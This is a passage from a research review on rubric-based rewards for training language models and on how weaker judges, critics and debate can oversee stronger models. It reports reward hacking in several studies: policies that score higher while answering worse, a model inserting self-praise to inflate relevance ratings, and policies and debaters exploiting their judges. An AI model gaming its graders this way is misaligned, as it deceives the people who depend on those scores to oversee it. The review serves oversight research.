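| Field | Change in appropriateness | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model |
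|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Writing clearly improved, even though its reward was an ordinary weighted sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggests that the writing policies may work new material into the text instead of adding it at the end, but does not settle the question. In science the two judges disagreed almost completely, so a researcher using only one would have reported a clear success or a clear failure, depending on the judge. This disagreement is a strong reason not to treat judgment without a rubric as the truth.

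Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, report gains from a rubric on a different kind of task. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite users' questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into four criteria: whether a query kept the user's meaning, named the important people or things, was specific, and was well formed. A fixed language model scored each query from 0 to 2 on each criterion.

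The rubric supplied 15–45% of the reward. The rest came mostly from a program that checked whether the search had found passages containing the known answer. When this program's score was the only reward, the top three search results included a passage with the answer for 71.9% of questions, the same as with no rewriting. Adding the rubric raised this to between 73.6% and 74.0%, depending on the rubric's weight.

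Bansal and colleagues then checked whether the policy had only learned to score well with the training judge. A separate model answered each question using the passages the policy found, and two judges not used in training rated the answers without the rubric. With the top three passages, adding the rubric to training raised the average rating from 0.743 to about 0.755 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both judges gave higher average ratings with rubric training at every rubric weight tested, and also when the model could use ten passages.

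This is a counterexample to the idea that rubric gains disappear once the rubric is out of view, but the gain is small. The judges also saw the correct answers, which makes them more trustworthy than Mahmoud and colleagues' panel but limits the result to questions with known answers. The comparison was with a policy trained on search results alone, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues compared the trained policy with the untrained one.

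Several features of the search task probably protected it. A query is a single line, and the reward fell if it ran over 240 characters, so the policy couldn't gain much by adding material. Most of the reward depended on the search results, so a query that sounded specific but found nothing useful earned little. In terms of the nine-unit example, the program covered the quality that the rubric might otherwise have left out.

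A length limit alone is not enough to protect qualities the rubric leaves out. Halving the response limit barely changed appropriateness in medicine, and a limit can even worsen the trade-off between qualities, because each sentence about one leaves less space for the others. Goel and colleagues also limited the length of their research plans, and experts preferred the plans written after training, but the judge in that study also checked every criterion against general guidelines about flaws and needless cost.

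The clearest difference between these cases is whether the reward also covers faults and results, though no experiment has isolated it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* came closest, with a rubric that tripled the weight of critical criteria and penalized needless tests that the original had rewarded. Appropriateness didn't improve, but the penalties made up only 2.6% of the total, so the policy still earned nearly all its reward for what its answers contained.

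## Whether a rubric can be extended beyond what its authors knew

Some researchers accept that a fixed rubric becomes outdated as training changes the model, but they think developers can keep it current by revising it during training. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that nobody can foresee every fault and merit, but that many become visible in the model's answers. In one of their examples, a model learned to praise itself with lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which led the judge to rate its answers as more relevant than they were. Few rubric authors would write a criterion against this in advance, but someone reading the answers could add one.

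They also give a mathematical reason for extending a rubric, in the form of a limit on how far an incomplete rubric can misdirect training:

$$\lVert g_U-g_R\rVert\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\rVert^2}\;\cdot\;\lVert w_I\rVert_1$$

Here $g_U$ is the average update the policy would receive if every criterion that matters counted towards the reward, and $g_R$ is the update from the listed criteria alone. The square root measures how strongly the probabilities of the policy's answers respond to changes in its parameters $\theta$, and $\lVert w_I\rVert_1$ is the total absolute weight of the unlisted criteria. If the sore-throat rubric lacked only the carbimazole warning, and the warning deserved a weight of 8, adding it would lower $\lVert w_I\rVert_1$ from 8 to 0. But a new criterion helps only if it matters, and a worthless one with a weight of 8 would add its own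 error.

### Comparing answers to find what is missing

At each training step, Rezaei and colleagues collect eight answers to a question from the current policy and eight from a control model, which is either the untrained policy or the policy from the previous step. Another model, o3-mini, compares the answers in pairs, one from each source, and turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into weighted criteria. Its instructions require every criterion to be based on one of the two answers. After merging duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the rubric for that step.

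Rezaei and colleagues report that adding criteria to human-written rubrics produced gains of up to 8% over training on the human-written rubrics alone. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GPT-4.1-mini as judge. The original rubrics averaged about 10 criteria for everyday requests and 18 for science and mathematics problems. They measured the gains on public benchmarks and on held-out questions. On the held-out questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro applied only the human-written criteria, so the extra criteria improved the model even by the original authors' standards.

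The models that wrote and applied the new criteria were probably both stronger than the policy. The method also depends on differences between answers. If one answer to the sore-throat question mentions a blood test and the other doesn't, o3-mini can propose a criterion about the test. Its instructions don't allow that criterion when neither answer mentions the test, even if o3-mini could supply the relevant facts about carbimazole.

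A developer can avoid this limit by comparing answers from models stronger than the policy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, do this because they think a rubric's errors about the best answers do the most harm. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, so the policy's performance depends more and more on how well the rubric ranks them. In a simplified model, the average true rank of the trained policy's answers, from 0 for the worst of the untrained policy's answers to 1 for the best, is

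$$V=\int_0^1 t(u)\,p(u)\,du,\qquad p(u)=\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{s/\beta}\,ds}$$

where $u$ is the rank that the rubric gives an answer, $t(u)$ is that answer's true rank, and $p(u)$ describes how common answers of rank $u$ become after training. The number $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the untrained policy, so training changes the policy more when $\beta$ is small. The factor $e^{u/\beta}$ gives the most weight to the answers that the rubric ranks highest.

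With $\beta=0.1$, a perfect rubric gives $V=0.90$. A rubric that reverses the order of the worse half of the answers still gives about 0.90, but one that reverses the better half gives only 0.60. The formula assumes that the rubric's errors depend only on an answer's true quality, which is unrealistic if the judge also favours length or a confident tone. But it explains why a rubric that easily separates bad answers from decent ones can still train a model badly.

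Zhang and colleagues refine a rubric by scoring a pool of answers with it and taking the two with the highest scores. GPT-4.1 looks for differences between the two and adds or changes criteria to reflect them. The process then repeats with the new rubric. In one medical case, two answers had tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of the answers mentioned.

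Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on rubrics made in different ways, with GPT-4.1-mini as judge. In the table, the weaker source of answers is Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger is Gemini 2.5 Pro. The win rates are how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of Qwen3-8B-Base. The last column is how often the rubric's scores matched GPT-4.1's choice of the better of two Qwen3-8B answers.

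| How GPT-4.1 made the rubric | Win rate, health | HealthBench score | Win rate, finance | Agreement on strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the question alone | 21.7% | 30.0 | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| Plus one pair of weaker answers | 22.4% | 29.1 | 39.1% | 42.2% |
| Plus one pair of stronger answers | 26.5% | 31.6 | 42.2% | 45.8% |
| Plus four pairs of stronger answers | 31.4% | 33.5 | 48.9% | 49.2% |
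| Plus four pairs from several strong models | 34.4% | 35.1 | 49.6% | 47.9% |

GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and decided the win rates, so some of the improvement may reflect its biases. HealthBench is a better check because physicians wrote its criteria, and the score there also rose by five points. Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably more capable than GPT-4.1, so the improvement is modest evidence that a model can learn useful criteria from answers better than its own. One pair of answers from the weaker Gemini model helped much less, which suggests that much of the new knowledge came from the answers.

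Even the best refined rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on fewer than half the pairs of strong answers, compared with about 70% of pairs from the weaker base model. Ties counted as errors, so a figure below 50% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. With refined rubrics, the policy also trained for longer before it started getting worse, but it still got worse. In Ye and Benton's experiments, too, rubric updates eventually stopped helping.

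### Attacking a rubric before training

Comparing answers reveals only the faults and merits those answers happen to have. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method, RubricArmor, in which a model instead writes answers that deliberately exploit the rubric.

1. A model drafts a rubric from the question alone.
2. An attacker, given the rubric, writes an answer that should meet every criterion but contains a serious defect.
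3. The judge confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a second judge confirms that the defect is real and serious.
4. A repair step revises the rubric. The judge checks that the bad answer now loses points, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria are still there.
5. The cycle repeats up to seven times, or stops after three rounds in a row without an accepted change.

For example, an attacker might write that Paris is the capital of France and lies in Asia. A rubric that checks only the name of the capital would give this answer full marks, so the repair step adds a criterion about the location.

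The researchers tested the finished rubrics on nine sets of paired answers, where a good rubric should give the better answer the higher score. GPT-4.1-mini applied the criteria, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite did everything else.

| How the model made the rubric | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Drafted it from the question | 70.11% |
| Described possible defects, then revised | 71.69% |
| Wrote answers without deliberate defects, then revised | 72.80% |
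| Compared strong answers, as in *Chasing the Tail* | 73.97% |
| Full RubricArmor | 77.09% |

Asking a model to think of gaps in its own rubric helped only a little. Asking it to write a bad answer that still passes the rubric helped much more, probably because the other steps could then check whether the defect was real. On one group of tests, the average number of criteria rose from 4.36 to 4.66, so the method mostly improved existing criteria rather than adding many new ones.

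Rubrics from RubricArmor also gave better training results. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained three small policies, all probably weaker than the model that wrote the rubrics, and RubricArmor did best on 13 of 15 measures. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a length-adjusted win rate of 28.9% on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests. Training on the first-draft rubrics raised it to 30.2%, and training on the repaired ones to 33.6%.

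Since one model played almost every role, most of the improvement must have come from knowledge it already had but hadn't used in its first draft. The result is good evidence that authors can find many of their own omissions by looking for answers that exploit the rubric, but much weaker evidence about things the author doesn't know. An attacker that didn't know about the danger of carbimazole wouldn't think to leave out the blood test, and a second judge with the same gap wouldn't recognize the omission as a defect.

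### Splitting criteria that every answer meets

*RuACT* (2026) extends a rubric during training by making its criteria more detailed. If all the answers to a question pass a criterion, or all fail it, the model learns nothing from that criterion under GRPO, which compares each answer with the group's average. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, all eight answers passed in 35.7% of cases and all eight failed in 25.2%. Yet when an independent judge looked more closely at criteria that every answer had passed, it found differences in quality in 71% of cases.

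Given only the question and such a criterion, a model proposes narrower criteria. The method keeps up to three that some of the current answers pass and others fail. These share half the original criterion's weight, so that splitting a requirement doesn't make it count for more.

The narrower criteria slightly raised the agreement between the reward's ranking of answers and the independent judge's, from 57.7% to 60.8%. When the researchers shuffled these criteria so that they no longer matched their original requirements, the reward separated even more pairs of answers, but agreement fell to 53.6%. It is therefore easier to find criteria that tell answers apart than to find criteria that identify differences that matter.

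Splitting criteria raised the trained policy's average score on four benchmarks from 56.5 to 57.3. The full method reached 59.1, but it also trains the policy to meet criteria that none of its answers had passed, and this step adds nothing to the rubric. The training judge, Qwen3-32B, was much larger than the policy.

*RuACT* can cover details that the authors left vague, but each new criterion has to fall under an old one. The sore-throat criterion about emergency signs might lead to one about how quickly the user should go to hospital, but it wouldn't lead to a warning about carbimazole.

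*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) also revises criteria during training, but its revisions are meant to preserve what the original rubric required. For example, it might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". The full method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, by 6.0 to 20.4 points over ordinary rubric training. The method also changed how the judge gave credit, so the gain doesn't come from better wording alone.

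### Rubrics written by models

If a rubric's authors don't know what it is missing, they could ask a stronger model to write one. *RubricBench* gives reason for caution about this, even with capable models. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers with human preferences and human-written rubrics. The table shows how often several judges chose the answer that people preferred.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human-written rubric |
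|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The seven judges tested were 22 to 28 points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with their own. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered only 26–54% of the human criteria. More computation didn't help. When GPT-4o-mini wrote 32 rubrics instead of four, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%. With only two human criteria per question, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% accuracy, compared with 58.0% with its own rubrics.

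The people who wrote these rubrics saw the request but not the answers, so the result also suggests that people can foresee more than a little of what matters. But the benchmark favours hard cases, including many where the worse answer is longer or looks more polished, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary questions. The human criteria and preferences may also reflect shared assumptions about what makes a good answer.

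The models often failed to understand what the user needed, so they could write a poor rubric even for a subject they knew well. One user asked for Java code to convert any SQL database query into a query for MongoDB, another kind of database. The human rubric required the answer to admit that covering every case was unrealistic. The model's rubric required particular software libraries and favoured an answer that falsely claimed to handle every case.

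### What happens when a model reviews a rubric

Developers can also ask a model to find gaps in an existing rubric. Asgari and colleagues tested this on their cloud-security rubrics. Over four rounds, a Claude model looked for ambiguous wording and for flaws that no criterion would catch, then revised the criteria. It had no labelled reports to guide it.

They began with two rubrics from their other tests. The hand-written rubric caught no unforeseen omissions. The label-taught rubric, which Opus had revised using 36 labelled reports, caught them all through its open coverage criterion. The table shows how review affected each rubric's main strength, with Sonnet as judge.

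| Reviewer | Hand-written rubric: correct reports passed | Label-taught rubric: unforeseen omissions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Before review | 97.2% | 100% |
| Opus, first run | 5.6% | 25.0% |
| Opus, second run | 11.1% | 8.3% |
| Sonnet | 63.9% | 25.0% |
| Haiku | 5.6% | 66.7% |

The reviewers made the hand-written rubric too strict, mostly by requiring reports to recommend fixes, which wasn't part of the task. The revised rubrics detected up to 91.7% of the unforeseen omissions, but this means little because they also rejected almost every correct report.

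The label-taught rubric got worse in a different way. Opus deleted the open criterion in nearly every environment and in one case called it vague. Sonnet replaced it with a list of the omissions it expected, so the criterion no longer caught other omissions. Haiku kept it but in several environments added that the inventory contained no further weakness, which was true of the inventory Haiku could see but not of the longer one the judge used.

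Reviewers often removed useful criteria. Across 12 series of revisions, they deleted 186 criteria, 78 of which had been the only one to catch some flawed report. Only two had ever contributed to failing a correct report. Reviewers allowed only to delete or merge criteria did no harm in the cloud tests, but they couldn't add missing ones.

Tests written by a model didn't reveal the problem. Before these reviews, the researchers had tried to repair Opus's overly strict first draft. The model wrote 72 test reports and marked which should pass, and the judge's verdicts matched its marks on at least 71 in every round. After three rounds, the rubric still passed only 5.6% of the correct reports, because the model had written the tests to its own mistaken standard. One revision based on the 36 labelled reports raised the figure to more than 80%.

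Asgari and colleagues found a similar pattern with human labels. On RAGTruth, Opus revised its rubric after seeing 48 labelled responses, and the share of faithful responses that passed rose from 42.9% to 71.4%. The share of unfaithful responses caught barely changed. One round of review without labels then lowered the share of faithful responses that passed to 46.4%.

All the reviewers were Claude models, and models from other companies might make different changes. But the main effects are too large to be explained by the small samples, and RubricArmor's results support the same conclusion. Asking a model to improve a rubric just by thinking about it helped little, while giving it evidence from actual answers did help.

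### Trusting or checking the model's criteria

Revision works best when someone involved can already recognize what is missing. If only the strong model can, developers must either trust its criteria, which means the rubric no longer provides an independent check on the model, or verify them, which requires some of the knowledge they lacked when they wrote the rubric. Asgari and colleagues add that a policy trained on rubrics revised by models of its own family may learn to meet that family's standards rather than do the task well. This could happen without anyone intending it, since the Claude reviewers had no reward for changing the rubrics.

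Supporters of revision can reply that people may recognize a good criterion they couldn't have written. Most people wouldn't think to ask about white blood cells when someone on carbimazole has a sore throat. But if a model proposes checking for this as a criterion, a doctor can confirm it in a few minutes by looking up the drug's warnings. The developer then has to check one general claim rather than the thousands of answers it might apply to.

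The study by Goel and colleagues came fairly close to testing this reply. Models drew criteria from finished papers, and experts judged 84% of these criteria necessary for a good research plan. But the experts may have been able to write many of them themselves, and their high approval rate doesn't show that they would have rejected bad criteria.

Opus inferred from 36 labelled reports that a report should mention every real weakness, although the labels showed only whether each report should pass. People may therefore be able to improve a rubric by recognizing bad answers, even if they can't say what is wrong with them. But the researchers in the cloud tests knew the correct labels because they had planted the problems, and the people who labelled RAGTruth's responses could compare each one with its source.

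A good criterion can be hard to recognize. Rezaei and colleagues give an example of what they consider a merit that a fixed rubric would miss. For a question about testing for carbon dioxide, the rubric mentions only that the gas turns limewater milky, and one answer adds that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. They treat the addition as a quality that training should reward. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion based on the addition would reward a false claim. A chemist would probably notice the error, but a busy reviewer without the relevant knowledge might approve the criterion.

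A criterion can also be sensible advice but a bad requirement. Recommending that someone close a public folder of payroll files is reasonable, but requiring every report to include that recommendation made correct reports fail. Reviewers may notice the problem only when they see how a criterion changes the verdicts on answers they have already judged, which is one reason to set rules for accepting revisions.

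None of these studies tests the reply directly. To do that, researchers could have a model propose both sound and unsound criteria in a field it knows better than the reviewers do, and count how many of each the reviewers accept. They would need specialists, or facts withheld from the reviewers, to establish which criteria were sound.

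## Rubrics compared with other ways of grading a stronger model

Even a flawed rubric is worth using if the alternatives are worse. A developer with a weak judge and little expert time could instead train the judge on an expert's comments, ask it for one overall rating, or have other models critique or debate the answer.

### Making a little expert grading go further

Ye and Benton compared several ways to use a small amount of expert grading, with Claude Opus standing in for the expert. In one setting, Opus 4.1 supervised Qwen3-8B as it learned to write 1,000-word stories. In the other, Opus 4.5 supervised Claude Haiku 4.5 as it learned to plan the first experiment for an AI alignment research proposal. Opus wrote a detailed critique of each output it graded, then gave a score out of 100.

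Training directly on these scores took roughly 100,000 gradings, far more than a few human experts could provide. In the cheaper methods, Opus graded only a small sample, and the model that served as the policy also served as the judge. Ye and Benton measured each method by its performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the improvement from direct expert grading that the cheaper method achieves:

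$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{S_{\text{method}}-S_{\text{start}}}{S_{\text{expert}}-S_{\text{start}}}$$

Each $S$ is the average score Opus gives one of three policies: the untrained policy, the policy trained with the cheaper method, or the policy trained on Opus's own scores. Training on Opus's scores raised the story scores by 39 points, so a cheaper method that raised them by 13.65 points would have a PGR of 13.65/39, or 35%.

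| Source of the reward | PGR, stories | PGR, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Opus's own scores | 100% | 100% |
| Weak judge with Opus's grading instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Weak judge with rubrics | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Weak judge fine-tuned on Opus's written gradings | 80–100% | 100% |

The model standing in for the expert was given ten outputs, with its own grades and the weak judge's grades, and wrote a rubric meant to bring the judge's scores closer to its own. Ye and Benton generated 10 or 20 rubrics this way and averaged the scores from the three that agreed best with Opus. Each rubric covered every story or every research plan, whereas HealthBench has a separate rubric for each conversation. When Ye and Benton tried separate rubrics for each task, the policy improved very little on stories and not at all on research plans.

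The shared rubrics clearly helped with stories, raising the gain from about 3 points to about 14. They made no real difference with research plans. Direct training had raised those scores by only 18 points, so 35% and 39% of that gain differ by less than a point, and Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may benefit less from explicit guidance. This fits the earlier finding that rubrics helped the smallest judges most, although the two settings also used different tasks.

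Updating the rubrics added little. Ye and Benton had Opus grade the policy again every 50 steps and wrote new rubrics when its scores fell. In both settings, nearly all the improvement came in the first round. On stories, the policy soon scored close to the maximum under the new rubrics too.

### Why the expert's comments worked better

Fine-tuning changed the judge's parameters so that it learned to reproduce Opus's critiques and scores. The version that used the fewest gradings trained the judge on 3,000 graded stories at first and 1,500 more in each later round. It recovered about 80% of the gap with roughly one-twentieth as many expert gradings as direct training. The rubrics needed only about one-fiftieth as many but were much less effective.

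The comments mattered more than the scores. A judge that learned only from Opus's comments did as well as one that also saw the scores. A judge that learned only to predict the scores did much worse, even with far more data, and the policy began to exploit it within 200 steps of every update. If the same is true of human experts, developers should ask them to explain what is good or bad about an answer, even if the experts would rather not score it.

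These results are good evidence about how to use a competent expert's time. They are much weaker evidence about overseeing models stronger than any expert, because Opus was more capable than the policy in both settings. Opus could recognize the policy's mistakes, and Ye and Benton relied on it to decide when to stop training, even for the weak judge with no rubric. An expert who knew less than the policy would make mistaken comments, and the fine-tuned judge would learn those mistakes. A PGR of 100% would then mean only that the policy had become as good as that expert's grading could make it.

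Rubrics recovered only about a third of the possible improvement even when the rubric writer was better at the task than the policy. This is discouraging for the harder case, where the writer is worse at the task than the policy.

Fine-tuned judges also become outdated. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three judges to choose the correct one of two answers to a mathematics problem, using answers from weaker models that solved 17–26% of the problems. The judges were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on answers from stronger models, which solved 42–50%. Two of the three judges were built on models no stronger than the weaker group, so this is a case of weak judges grading stronger models. Retraining on the stronger models' answers improved accuracy by up to 7.6 points but required knowing which of those answers were correct.

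### One overall score or many verdicts

A developer with a rubric must decide whether the judge should apply it all at once or one part at a time. RAND researchers compared the two approaches in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), using five judges: Claude 3.5 Haiku, and both the full-size and mini versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They measured the average gap between the judges' scores and experts' scores, as a share of the scoring scale. The ranges in the table run from the best judge to the worst.

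| Material graded | Error, whole rubric at once | Error, separate parts |
|---|---|---|
| 235 essays by school pupils | 11.9–13.6% | 13.6–18.0% |
| 596 responses to harmful requests | 9.8–14.6% | 19.6–38.7% |
| 48 answers to biology questions | 12.0–26.3% | 13.6–15.5% |
| Attempts by AI agents to order DNA | 3.8–10.5% | 7.6–13.1% |

Grading everything at once worked better on three of the four tasks. This agrees with the training experiments in which a single rating based on the whole rubric did better than adding up separate verdicts. The result isn't evidence against rubrics, since the judge still had the full rubric.

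How the researchers divided the rubrics may explain part of the result. For the essays and the harmful requests, another model split the experts' rubric into smaller criteria, and an algorithm set their weights using artificial examples. The human score for a harmful request was the number of people, out of three, who thought the model had carried it out. Replacing that one question with nine smaller ones probably changed what the judge was measuring.

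For the biology questions, experts had written the separate items, up to 22 per question. The three smaller judges did better when they checked one item at a time, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly worse. The differences were mostly within the margin of error, but they suggest that separate criteria can help a weak judge when an expert has written them well.

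The study provides little evidence about grading stronger models. School pupils wrote the essays and Mistral-7B, a small model, answered the biology questions, so the judges were probably more capable than most of the writers. The researchers also didn't train a model on the scores, so they couldn't see whether either method was easier to exploit.

### Critics that can raise unlisted faults

A single rating lets a judge consider faults that no criterion mentions, but the judge still has to notice them. A second model, acting as a critic, can point them out. In the sore-throat example, it could object that the reply leaves out the carbimazole warning. The judge would then only have to check whether the objection is right, whereas an open coverage criterion would require the judge to notice the omission unaided.

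Checking an objection is still harder than applying a good criterion. A critic may be mistaken or invent a problem, so the judge must decide whether the fault is real and how serious it is.

In the version of debate that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge chooses between them. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested both in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and consultant and mostly weaker models as judges.

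Debate produced more accurate judgments than consultancy on every type of task, but consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Comparing debate with the judge answering alone is more informative. Debate helped most judges when only the debaters could read an article containing the answer. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped slightly or not at all.

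Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen. Judges accepted its wrong answers as often as its right ones. With debate, judges caught more of the wrong answers but accepted somewhat fewer of the right ones. These results are a good reason not to let a strong model's defence of its own answer determine its reward.

### When a weak judge can use a critic

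*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A strong model wrote a solution and argued for it. The same model also acted as a critic that could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The table compares this setup with consultancy, using macro-F1.

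| Strong model (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change in judge's macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

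The graded model was stronger than the judge in every pair, so this experiment is among the most relevant to overseeing stronger models. In the three pairs where the critic helped, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many correct solutions as before. This is useful for training, because accepting a wrong solution reinforces the mistake.

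Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks its claims rather than just summarizing them. Neither condition held in the two pairs that showed no benefit. With only five pairs, the experiment can't show whether one condition matters more than the other.

Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one independent critique provided most of the benefit with less work. But in these problems, a critic could give concrete evidence that the judge could work through, such as an input that makes a program fail. Checking the objection about carbimazole would require medical knowledge or a reliable reference.

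People may be able to use debate better than weak models can. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy brought no improvement. Guessing would give 50%, and people who had read a debate were still wrong 42.4% of the time.

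With model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. In panels of copies of the same model, outnumbered judges that began with the right answer gave it up more often than outnumbered judges that began with the wrong answer corrected theirs. Discussion among similar judges can therefore make an error worse.

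Carro and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026 that found different effects of training models with debate. In one, it led to less reward hacking than ordinary training with an AI judge. In the other, it improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. None of the debate experiments described here compared debate with a rubric on the same answers, so there is no direct evidence about which works better.

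### Weak critics that don't give a verdict

A weak model can also criticize a stronger one without grading it. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answered a question, a weaker model commented on the answer, and the strong model revised it. The comment could be as general as a suggestion to check a boundary case. The weak model didn't have to know the right answer, and the strong model could use its own knowledge to act on the comment.

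With the smaller Phi-4-mini as critic, Phi-4's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 61.6% to 72.1%, but its score on GPQA-Diamond rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. In another test, comments from Qwen3-1.7B helped the larger Qwen3-8B solve 45 of 60 competition mathematics problems instead of 43.

Jin and colleagues didn't test revision without a critique, so part of the gain may come from having a second try. They did test harmful critiques, chosen where possible because they had turned a correct answer into a wrong one. With 16 attempts at each IFEval task, the chance that at least one succeeded was 77.8% without revision, 90.8% with ordinary critiques and 88.0% with harmful ones. But on GPQA-Diamond, the harmful critiques removed the whole benefit, so the quality of the critiques mattered there.

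Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to answer as if it had already received the critique. This raised its average IFEval score to 68.7% at best. On a held-out set of GPQA questions, its score rose from 38.2% to 42.7% but then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The researchers kept a critique for training only if it led to a correct answer and passed a rubric check for relevance and usefulness. The supervision therefore came partly from known correct answers, which a developer wouldn't have for the hardest tasks.

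This method requires less of the weak model than a rubric does, but it doesn't produce a grade, so the developer still needs another way to check whether the revised answer is good.

### Combining them with a rubric

Developers can use a rubric for known requirements and a critic to look for other faults. For the sore-throat reply, the judge would first apply the five criteria and then consider any objection from the critic. To limit the effect of false objections, the judge could deduct points only if a medical reference supports the objection. If the objection also applied to other questions, the developer could add it to the rubrics for those questions.

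A rubric can also help train the judge. In *EnGRICH* (2026), a judge writes a free-form critique comparing two answers. Another model lists one to five points that a good critique of those answers should cover, and a third model checks the judge's critique against the list. The critique can still include other points, but training favours the listed ones, so the method only partly avoids the problem of incomplete lists.

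Debate can improve the rubric before anyone uses it. For *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for software documentation, one model wrote the criteria and a model from a different family challenged them. The two debated the criteria and revised or removed those they couldn't justify. On 21 items, the finished rubrics covered 89% of the requirements the software's maintainers had listed, weighted by importance. That figure is for the whole process, not the debate alone. Two models could also agree to remove a useful criterion, as the Claude reviewers did when they deleted the open coverage criterion from the cloud-security rubrics.

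*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for conversations in which a person decides whether to accept a model's answer. The model can argue for its answer, but acceptance depends only on whether the answer passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on the chance that a false claim gets through. Suppose that limit is 30% and the checks fail independently. The chance that a false claim passes five of them is then at most

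$$0.3^5\approx 0.0024$$

or about one in 400. If all five checks share the same blind spot, it could still be as high as 30%.

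## What criterion-level verdicts let people audit

When a judge decides each criterion separately, people can check each verdict. This is an advantage even though a judge that gives one overall rating can grade as well, and did better in several experiments. Chen and colleagues argue that rubrics make an assessment transparent by dividing it into parts.

Two replies can get the same score for different reasons. The sore-throat reply scored 0.64 because it met three criteria but gave a dose it shouldn't have given. A reply that avoided the dose but never mentioned when to seek emergency care could also score 0.64. A developer would need the separate verdicts to know what to fix in each reply.

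An auditor can re-check the verdict on one criterion without regrading the whole reply, look for the sentence that supports it, and trace a bad grade to the criterion responsible. The auditor can also easily compare two judges and read only the cases where they differ. In the cloud-security tests by Asgari and colleagues, judges disagreed on so few decisions that one person could read them all.

Such disagreements can also expose human mistakes. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading written legal answers, describes a study of US law exams that examined the largest differences between a professor's grades and a model's, and found that both the professor and the model had made errors. However, comparing judges can't reveal mistakes they share.

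### Checking a sample of verdicts

To estimate how often a judge is wrong, an auditor can draw verdicts at random and decide each one afresh. If the judge's error rate is $e$, the chance that $n$ random verdicts contain no error is $(1-e)^n$. For an error rate of 1% and 300 verdicts, this is

$$0.99^{300}\approx 0.049$$

If 300 verdicts contain no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. A single error would raise that limit to about 1.6%. For other large samples of $n$ verdicts with no errors, the limit is roughly $3/n$.

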